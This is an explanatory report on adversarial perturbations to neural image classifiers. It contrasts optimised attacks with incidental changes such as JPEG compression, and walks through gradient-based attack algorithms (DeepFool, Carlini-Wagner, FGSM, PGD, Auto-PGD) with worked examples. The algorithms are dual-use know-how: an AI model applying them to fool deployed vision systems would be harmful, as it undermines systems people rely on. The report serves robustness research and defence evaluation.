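# Strong and weak adversarial perturbations: optimised attacks and incidental image changes

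## How a small change to an image can mislead a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "fox" or "whale". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. These networks are highly accurate on ordinary photographs, yet a change too slight for a person to notice can make one return the wrong label. This report calls the change an optimised, or "strong", perturbation if somebody computed it by searching for an alteration that makes a particular model err. An incidental, or "weak", perturbation is an unintended by-product of capturing, storing or processing the image, such as saving it as a JPEG file or shrinking it to a thumbnail.

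### Images as lists of numbers

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Most files use 8 bits per number, which gives 256 levels from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, with neighbouring levels 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. The numbers form a list (a vector) *x* of length *d*. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, *d* = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so the photograph is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, added to *x* value by value.

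The experiments repeatedly use two collections of images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has over 14 million hand-labelled images, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and most research uses the subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories that was used in an annual competition from 2010. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (*d* = 3,072) in 10 classes.

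### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier with *K* classes is a function *f* that turns *x* into *K* scores, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly, and top-1 error is the share that it gets wrong. ImageNet results often also include top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 test set. By 2015 the winning top-5 error was 3.57%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

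The decision boundary is the set of points at which two classes tie for the highest score. A perturbation changes the label when it carries the image across that boundary, so the image's distance from the boundary matters, and this distance cannot be inferred from clean accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example that can be worked through by hand. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical-line images are also very slightly brighter, because a small constant is added to every pixel, and the horizontal-line images are very slightly darker.

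In the smallest version, each image has four greyscale pixels. With a constant of 0.05, an image of a vertical line on the left has pixel values, row by row, of (1.05, 0.05, 1.05, 0.05), and one of a horizontal line at the top has (0.95, 0.95, −0.05, −0.05). (The example allows values slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.) Because there are only two classes, the classifier needs just one score, which Fawzi and his co-authors calculate as half the sum of the pixel values, minus 1. A positive score means "vertical" and a negative one "horizontal". The vertical image scores 0.1 and the horizontal one −0.1, and the classifier labels every image correctly.

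Darkening each pixel of the vertical image by 0.05 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a score of exactly 0. Any further darkening flips the label to "horizontal", although the line still runs from top to bottom. The classifier separates the two classes perfectly, but it relies on a difference in overall brightness that a person would hardly see. A slightly more complex classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels together can separate the same images by the direction of the line. It also makes no errors, and the smallest change that flips its label visibly redirects the line. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on unaltered images can therefore differ greatly in how much disturbance they withstand. A classifier can also be immune to perturbation but useless, as when it returns the same label for every image.

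The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. In classification, it is usually calculated by converting the scores to probabilities and taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker looking for a damaging change keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

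The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list of *d* numbers, *g*₁ to *g*_d, one for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises while the others stay fixed. For a small perturbation,

loss(*x* + δ) ≈ loss(*x*) + *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*_dδ_d.

The same arithmetic works for a score. In the four-pixel example, the score has a gradient of ½ at every pixel, so darkening all four by 0.05 lowers it by 4 × ½ × 0.05 = 0.1, just enough to reach the boundary. In a deep network, the gradient differs from pixel to pixel and from image to image. Computing it still takes little computation, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, because it can be done with backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training. An attacker can use the gradient to tell which pixel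 values to raise and which to lower, whereas JPEG software changes pixel values without using it.

### How large is a small change?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that reduces a list of numbers to a single length. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest entry when signs are ignored.

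Darkening all four pixels of the example by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.0025) = 0.1. Darkening only the first pixel, by 0.1, gives the same L2 norm but doubles the L-infinity norm to 0.1. This second change lowers the score by only 0.05, so the label stays "vertical", whereas the first change reaches the boundary.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm an attacker may use. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives the standard condition for success. The attacker must find a perturbation δ with norm at most ε such that *x* + δ is a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring class for *x* + δ is not the correct one.

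A common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. It lets every value in the image rise or fall by up to eight of the 255 steps, so a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. In the four-pixel example, this budget is too small to flip the label. Changing every pixel by eight steps lowers the score from 0.1 to about 0.04, and the attacker would need thirteen steps to flip it.

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) pairs an L∞ budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and describes both as conventional. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 1.7, well over 0.5. The L2 budget, however, lets an attacker move a single value by half its range. For a 224 by 224 photograph, moving every value by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 12. One therefore needs to know the norm, the number of pixels and the scale of the values to interpret ε.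 For example, Goodfellow and his co-authors changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph using a perturbation with ε = 0.007, which was the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale of that network's inputs.

Budgets also depend on the images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 0.3, almost ten times as much, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and his co-authors had justified a similarly large budget of 0.25 by pointing out that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can easily read the digits even after a large shift in grey level.

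A perturbation budget assumes that a change within it is too small to alter what the picture really shows, so any change of label must be the classifier's mistake. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm budgets highly limited and a poor match for real threats, since a real attacker has no reason to respect an L-infinity bound. They still defend these budgets because the definition is exact enough to test. They also think a classifier that fails under such a bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though they do not claim the converse.

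### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Carlini and his co-authors regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works.

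The main division in attackers' knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the output, which may be the full list of scores or only the winning label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

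NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they require only the interface open to any user. Researchers still test mainly with white-box access, because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones. Withstanding an attacker who knows little about the model is weak evidence that a defence would hold against others.

An attacker who knows the model can still fail by ignoring the defence around it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of that defence. For example, some defences distort the model's gradients, which misdirects attacks that follow them. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can recover a useful gradient by querying the model many times or using a different loss. Carlini and his co-authors conclude that testing a defence only with non-adaptive attacks has very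 limited value, and NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

Carlini and his co-authors let a defender keep some things secret, but not the method. They take this rule from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is private. Fresh random numbers drawn for each image can serve as a key, but a fixed random vector added to every output cannot, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

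### The discovery of 2013, and a puzzle about it

Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently used gradients to compute inputs that evade classifiers.

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a small change to an image can mislead a deep network. They searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network output a class they had chosen. In one test, they altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it labelled every altered copy "ostrich", although each copy looked the same as the original. They named such inputs adversarial examples. They also found that the same perturbation could mislead a different network trained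 on a different part of the data, so the errors could not be due to chance features of one training run.

*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reports that the average perturbation needed to fool GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, on ImageNet has an L2 norm about 100 times smaller than that of a typical photograph.

Szegedy and his co-authors suggested that ordinary testing had missed adversarial examples because a random draw of photographs almost never includes one, even though they lie near virtually every test image. Random tests are also bad at exposing rare failures in general. Carlini and his co-authors calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure.

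*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) reported that compression, resizing and cropping produce small perturbations that change a classifier's label. Until then, it was an open question whether such perturbations could arise unintentionally, and the account above implied that a photograph would be fairly safe if nobody was attacking it.

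A JPEG artefact that makes a network misclassify an image might be a mild case of what Szegedy's search found, or a different problem that produces the same wrong label. The practical question is whether protection against one also protects against the other. Carlini and his co-authors give a reason to think that protection against attacks extends to incidental changes. They argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. But the argument covers only random changes that the adversary could also have made. Cropping a photograph and stretching it back to size shifts every edge in it, and the values at a sharp edge change by far more than an adversary limited to 8/255 could change them.

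## What "strong" and "weak" mean, and the other names in use

Strong and weak perturbations are distinguished by their origin rather than their size. An attacker selects a strong perturbation from many possible changes because it makes a particular model fail. A weak perturbation, such as a careless crop, comes from a process that works the same way regardless of the model. Both kinds can make a classifier misclassify a photograph, and the crop often changes the pixel values more than the attack does.

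"Strong" and "weak" are not established names for this distinction. Researchers apply both words to perturbations and attacks in several other senses, so "strong perturbations" in a paper may well mean something else.

Selection is also distinct from intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sorts AI risks by intent, into unintentional safety risks, such as system flaws, and intentional security threats, such as adversarial attacks. An engineer who attacks her own network to find its faults means no harm, yet her perturbations are as optimised as an attacker's. Conversely, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) recounts how Hosseini and co-workers deliberately caused errors in Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017 with impulse noise (specks of wrong colour scattered at random), whose placing does not depend on Google's model. A defence receives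 only the altered pixels, so its success depends on whether somebody fitted them to the model, not on the motive.

### The names that papers use

Zheng and colleagues nearly divide perturbations by origin, calling adversarial perturbations "contrived" and the effects of compression, resizing and cropping "naturally occurring". *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) describes adversarial perturbations as "specifically optimized" to cause errors. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) describes "real-world-perturbations" that happen by chance or accident, for example through measurement errors.

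Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish worst-case performance on "classifier-tailored" perturbations from average-case performance on "classifier-agnostic" ones. Their own benchmarks measure only average-case performance, using ordinary image changes that they call "common corruptions" and "common perturbations". In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) found the notion of robustness "ill-defined" across the literature. They divide it into adversarial and natural robustness, and list "common corruptions" and "degradations" as other names for natural perturbations.

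Some of this vocabulary is misleading. The "natural" perturbations in an experiment are often simulated. For example, an algorithm generates the fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test images. The word "attack" does not always imply a search, either. In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) classify ordinary noise and pixelation as "corruption attacks", and use "generalized noise" for both corruptions and adversarial examples.

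### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, D is the distribution of such pairs, and ∼ means "drawn from". The corruption *c* is a function that alters an image, for example by JPEG compression. P is the probability that the classifier *f* labels the altered image correctly. C is the set of corruptions, each with a frequency, and E is the average of P over C, weighted by those frequencies. If a classifier gets 80% of compressed images and 60% of blurred images right, and the two corruptions are equally common, its corruption robustness is 70%.

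The frequencies of corruptions should approximate those in the real world, but the paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, weights its 15 types equally. JPEG compression surely affects photographs far more often than frost on the lens does.

For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a popular formulation:

min_{‖δ‖_p < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here ‖δ‖_p is the norm of the perturbation δ (L2 if *p* = 2, L-infinity if *p* = ∞), and *b* is the budget, elsewhere written ε. The minimum is the lowest accuracy that any δ within the budget produces. The formula does not weight perturbations by how often they occur, so a δ within the budget counts in full even if it would almost never arise by chance.

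Read literally, the formula makes the attacker choose one δ and add it to every image. Researchers usually measure something harsher, in which the attacker chooses a new δ for each image. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, accordingly place the worst case inside the average:

E_{(x,y)∼D} [ sup_{x′ ∈ N_ε(x)} ℓ(m(x′), y) ].

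N_ε(x) is the set of permitted images within distance ε of *x*, *m* is the model, ℓ is the loss, and "sup" means the largest value the loss reaches in that set. The corresponding accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted δ.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose there are ten images and ten equally frequent changes, and change 1 fools the classifier only on image 1, change 2 only on image 2, and so on. The classifier still gets nine of the ten images right under each change, so its average accuracy and its accuracy under the worst single change are both 90%. An attacker who picks a change for each image can fool it on all ten, which reduces its accuracy to 0%.

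A classifier's worst-case accuracy over a set of image changes can never be higher than its average accuracy over the same set. It may still be more accurate against attacks than on corruptions, because the norm budget that limits the attacks excludes most crops and blurs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, the probability that a prediction stays the same after a minor change, whether or not the prediction was correct. (Their formula uses ε for the change itself, not the budget.) Scher and Trügler apply the idea to one input at a time. They estimate the probability that a real-world perturbation flips a given prediction, and compare it with the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, which an attack tries to find. They argue that the distance is no substitute for the probability. Two images can be equally far from the nearest error, even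 if one has errors in almost every direction and the other only in a direction that a perturbation would rarely take by chance.

### Other meanings of "strong"

"Strength" often refers to the size of a perturbation. Zheng and colleagues list "Gaussian noise strength" values up to 0.2, where strength is the standard deviation of the random number added to each pixel value. On a 224 by 224 photograph, noise of strength 0.2 has an L2 norm of about 78, more than six times that of an attack that moves every value by 8/255. The noise is still weak by origin, because it isn't optimised to fool the model, and a defence that handles it may fail against the smaller attack.

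When researchers call an attack strong, they may instead mean that it searches thoroughly. The "weak attacks" in the title of Uesato and colleagues' paper are searches that miss harmful changes. In their tests on ImageNet, one denoising defence had an accuracy of 75% under its original evaluation and 0% under a better search with the same budget of 2/255. The weak attack also optimised its perturbations, but did so poorly. Any search may miss harmful changes, so accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on adversarial robustness. Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals.

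An adversary may also be called "stronger" because the threat model grants it more knowledge or access, with white-box access being the most. More knowledge does not guarantee a better search. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several defences to near zero with a method that needs only the model's outputs. It nudges the image in random directions, compares the resulting scores and uses them to decide which way to move the image. An attack that follows gradients needs to know more about the model, but can still do worse if the defence has made the gradients useless.

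Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, use the word for a step in training. Their method looks for the network that solves

min_g Σ_i max_{‖r⁽ⁱ⁾‖ ≤ c} ℓ(g(x_i + r⁽ⁱ⁾), y_i).

For each training image x_i with label y_i, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation r⁽ⁱ⁾, of norm at most *c*, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation finds the network *g* with the lowest total loss on the perturbed images. The "adversary" is the inner maximisation, which is part of the defender's own training procedure. The same abstract calls a way of finding adversarial examples "empirically stronger" if it lowers the classifier's accuracy more for perturbations of a given size. In one illustration, three perturbations of a handwritten 8 all have an L2 norm of 1.5, but one leaves the label at 8 and the other two change it to 3.

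The strong adversary is not especially strong by that standard. The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly, so Huang and colleagues compute a gradient once and move the image the full distance *c* in the direction it gives. They left a slightly more damaging method out of training because it takes *K* times as much computation for *K* classes. A network trained against a "strong adversary" may not withstand strong attacks. Liu and colleagues report that some adversarially trained networks resist single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to iterative ones, which recompute the gradient after each of many small steps.

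### Visibility and the hard cases

Many definitions require an adversarial perturbation to be imperceptible. Tocchetti and colleagues include this condition, as do Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* A thesis by Jabary (2025), *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, challenges the tradition. Visibility is in fact independent of origin, since all four combinations occur:

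| | Invisible | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimised** | Szegedy's altered photographs, which AlexNet labelled "ostrich" | A printed patch with a computed pattern |
| **Incidental** | The difference between two neighbouring video frames, to which a network gave scores of 27% and 63% for "fox" in an example from Zheng and colleagues | JPEG compression at quality 10 |

An adversarial patch is a small picture, often a sticker, designed to make a model misread scenes that contain it. The patch is plainly visible, but it is still a strong perturbation because an attacker uses a search to find its pattern. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a 50 by 50 patch covers about 5% of the area and may change pixel values across their full range, about 32 times the common L-infinity budget of 8/255.

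JPEG at quality 10 out of 100 leaves visible blocks and smears. It can change an image far more than an attack does, but the software applies the same procedure whatever model will read the file. However, knowing that an image was compressed with JPEG isn't enough to classify the change as optimised or incidental. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses JPEG at quality 75 to remove attacks. An attacker could also try every quality setting and submit the file that fooled the model. The result would count as optimised because the attacker selected it, even if from only about a hundred candidates.

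Some experiments fall in between. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) tunes six kinds of ordinary image change until each lowers a classifier's accuracy by as much as an attack does. This tuning uses the model's failures only to set how severe each kind of change is, whereas an attack can set every pixel value of every image separately. The tuned changes are therefore much closer to the incidental end.

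Random noise can be exactly as large as an attack. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value in a photograph rises or falls by 8/255. The noise then has the same L2 norm as an attack that changes every value by its full budget of 8/255, and differs only in the pattern of rises and falls. The coin tosses don't depend on the model, so the noise is weak. Repeating them until a pattern fools the model would make this a search, though an inefficient one. Rozsa and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type as "guess and check" and warn that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) suggests a reason, proving that the adversarial examples near an image may occupy an exponentially small part of the surrounding space.

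The oddest case is a photograph that nobody has altered. Rozsa and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 40 facial attributes, such as "male" or "young", on about 160,000 pictures of faces. They then took training pictures that the networks still got wrong and searched for an invisible edit that would correct the label. If such an edit η′ exists for a picture x′ with correct label *y*, so that

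f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′ + η′) = y,

they call x′ a natural adversarial image. Their test for invisibility is a similarity score designed to match human perception, with a threshold of 0.95. (The paper prints the condition as a score below the threshold, apparently by mistake, since a higher score means that two pictures look more alike.) Nearly 73% of the misclassified training pictures were natural adversarial images. The search also succeeded more often on misclassified pictures than on correctly classified ones.

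Such a photograph is neither strong nor weak by origin, because it contains no perturbation. Someone computed the edit that makes the model succeed. "Adversarial" here means only that the picture lies just on the wrong side of a decision boundary. The 73% therefore does not estimate how often ordinary processing causes errors. It also does not imply that ordinary processing would often correct them, since each correction came from a search.

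## How optimised perturbations are computed

An attacker can set up the search for a damaging perturbation in two ways. One is to look for the smallest change that makes the classifier err:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) giving a wrong label.

The other is to fix a budget in advance and look for the most damaging change within it, which Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes as

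maximise L(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss and *y* is the correct label, and in both problems *x* + δ must remain a valid image. A smallest-change attack produces a distance for each image, so papers report an average perturbation size. A budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, so papers report the model's accuracy on the perturbed images.

Solving the smallest-change problem exactly would also show whether a budget attack can succeed, because it can succeed only if the smallest damaging change fits within ε. Nobody can do this for networks of useful size. *RobustBench*, a 2021 benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, notes that computing the exact accuracy within a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method can do it in a manageable time as the network grows. The attacks below are all approximate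 searches.

### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

Take a linear classifier with three input values and the score

*s* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 0.98.

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.98 = 0.12, so its label is A. The gradient of the score at every point is the list of weights, (2, −1, 3).

Suppose the attacker may move each value by up to 0.05. Lowering the first and third values and raising the second gives (0.45, 0.55, 0.15). The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.30, to −0.18, and the label changes to B.

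There are eight ways to move all three values by exactly 0.05, and they give scores of 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12 (twice), 0.02, −0.08 and −0.18. Only the last two flip the label, so an attacker who picked the directions at random would succeed a quarter of the time, while one who used the signs of the gradient would succeed on the first try. With 150,528 values instead of three, random directions succeed far less often.

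### Searching for the smallest change

In the search that Szegedy and his co-authors ran, the requirement was *f*(*x* + δ) = *l*, where *l* is the label they had chosen. This is awkward for an optimiser, because a label either changes or does not, and gives no hint of which way to move. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise *c*‖δ‖ + L(*x* + δ, *l*), with every value of *x* + δ between 0 and 1.

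The loss now measures how far the network is from answering *l*, and *c* is the price of distortion. If *c* is very high, the best choice is to leave the image alone. If it is very low, the attack succeeds but changes more than it needs to. The attacker solves the problem repeatedly for different values of *c* and looks for the highest price at which the label still changes. (The original text asks for the minimum *c*, which would suit a formula in which *c* multiplies the loss.)

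The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates how the function curves from the gradients of recent steps and keeps each pixel value within its permitted range. On 64 photographs altered to fool AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The method was slow because each image needed many rounds of optimisation.

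DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, is much faster because it starts from a case with an exact answer. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the boundary is flat, and the shortest route to it runs at a right angle:

δ = −(*s* / ‖*w*‖₂²) *w*.

In the example, ‖*w*‖₂² = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, so δ = −(0.12/14) × (2, −1, 3), or about (−0.017, 0.009, −0.026). Its L2 norm is 0.032. The smallest change in the L-infinity norm instead moves every value by the same amount, 0.12/6 = 0.02, in the direction that lowers the score.

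A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, and repeats the calculation from the new point. When there are many classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each other class and steps towards the nearest one. It stops when the predicted label changes. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

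Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network and found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm in 1.1 seconds each. L-BFGS took over 50 seconds to reach 2.4%. DeepFool is greedy, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty approach and improved its parts. Their L2 attack solves

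minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(*x* + δ) − Z_t(*x* + δ), −κ ).

The Z values are the network's raw scores, or logits, before it converts them to probabilities, and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for *t*. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal. A larger κ makes the search continue until the score for *t* is higher by κ.

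For the three-value classifier with *c* = 0.01, the best trade-off is δ = −0.005 × (2, −1, 3), which lowers the score only from 0.12 to 0.05, so the attack fails. At *c* ≈ 0.017, the solution reaches the boundary at the same point that DeepFool finds. Any higher *c* gives the same solution here, but in a deep network a needlessly high value gives changing the label so much weight that the search does little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest *c* that works, trying 20 values with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

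They compared seven penalties and found that the choice mattered a great deal. The usual loss, based on probabilities, did poorly because its gradient is almost zero around a confidently classified image and then grows abruptly. In their measurements, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of *c* large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient grows. Logits change much more evenly during the search, so one value of *c* can work from start to finish.

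The attack also keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(*w*ᵢ) + 1) and optimising *w*ᵢ. It then rounds each value to one of the 256 valid levels. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, in which case a second search adjusts one value at a time until the label changes again. In an extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled the Inception v3 network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

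The new attacks also defeated a published defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. In its original tests, the defence had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the earlier ones had mostly failed because their search methods were weak.

### Searching within a budget

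The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient:

*x*_adv = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(*x*, *y*)).

∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. To aim for a chosen label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

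The use of signs follows from the linear approximation, in which changing the *i*th value by δᵢ changes the loss by *g*ᵢδᵢ. An L-infinity budget limits each value's change to ε separately, so the loss rises most when every value changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component. The total increase is ε(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*_d|). An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

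FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, and it gives the change to (0.45, 0.55, 0.15) in the worked example. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested such a classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The same budget made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. With step size α, it works as follows.

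1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, or outside the range from 0 to 1, bring it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

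As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π( *x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(*x*ᵗ, *y*)) ),

where Π, the projection, is the correction in step 4. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. "Descent" is correct if one thinks of it as minimising the loss with its sign reversed.)

In the worked example, with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the first step takes the score from 0.12 to 0 and the second takes it to −0.12. A third step would move each value 0.06 from its start, so the projection limits the change to 0.05 and the score ends at −0.18. PGD and FGSM give the same result here because the gradient of a linear classifier is constant. On a deep network the gradient changes, and PGD adjusts its direction at each step.

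The two types of attack are hard to compare fairly. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM took a tenth of the time DeepFool did, but its perturbations were about 25 times larger. However, they measured size with the L2 norm, for which FGSM was not designed. They also gave FGSM a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, whereas DeepFool fits the size to each image.

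### Why one step overstates robustness

FGSM computes the slope at the original image, then steps to the edge of the budget as if the slope were constant. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 0.03 and then lowers it, so that by 0.05 the loss is below its starting level. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM would therefore reduce the loss. PGD with steps of 0.01 stays close to the peak at 0.03, because the gradient changes sign once the pixel has passed it.

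Some evidence suggests that the linearity assumption is least reliable in the direction FGSM takes. Many networks are made up of a huge number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along that direction than along random ones. This counts against Goodfellow's explanation that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. It can be consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, because the logit can rise steadily across many short linear pieces. The changes in slope between pieces may still affect exactly where the best point lies.

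Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, then attacked it with FGSM and PGD using the same budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

The error can be much greater if the defender has also trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and his co-authors found that, for large budgets, networks trained this way learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

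More steps do not guarantee a good search either. Mądry and his co-authors ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture held up well for their own network, since the much more thorough tests in the next paragraphs reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from their paper only to 44.04%. It failed badly for some other defences.

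### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. The attack keeps jumping over good points if its steps are too large and explores little if they are too small. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

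When a network is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, can become too small to use. If the logits for three classes are 5, 0 and −5, the first class has a probability of about 0.993, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 minus that probability, or about 0.007. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all predicted labels unchanged but shrinks this difference to about 2 × 10⁻²², which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

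Croce and Hein proposed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(*z*_y − max_{i≠y} *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎).

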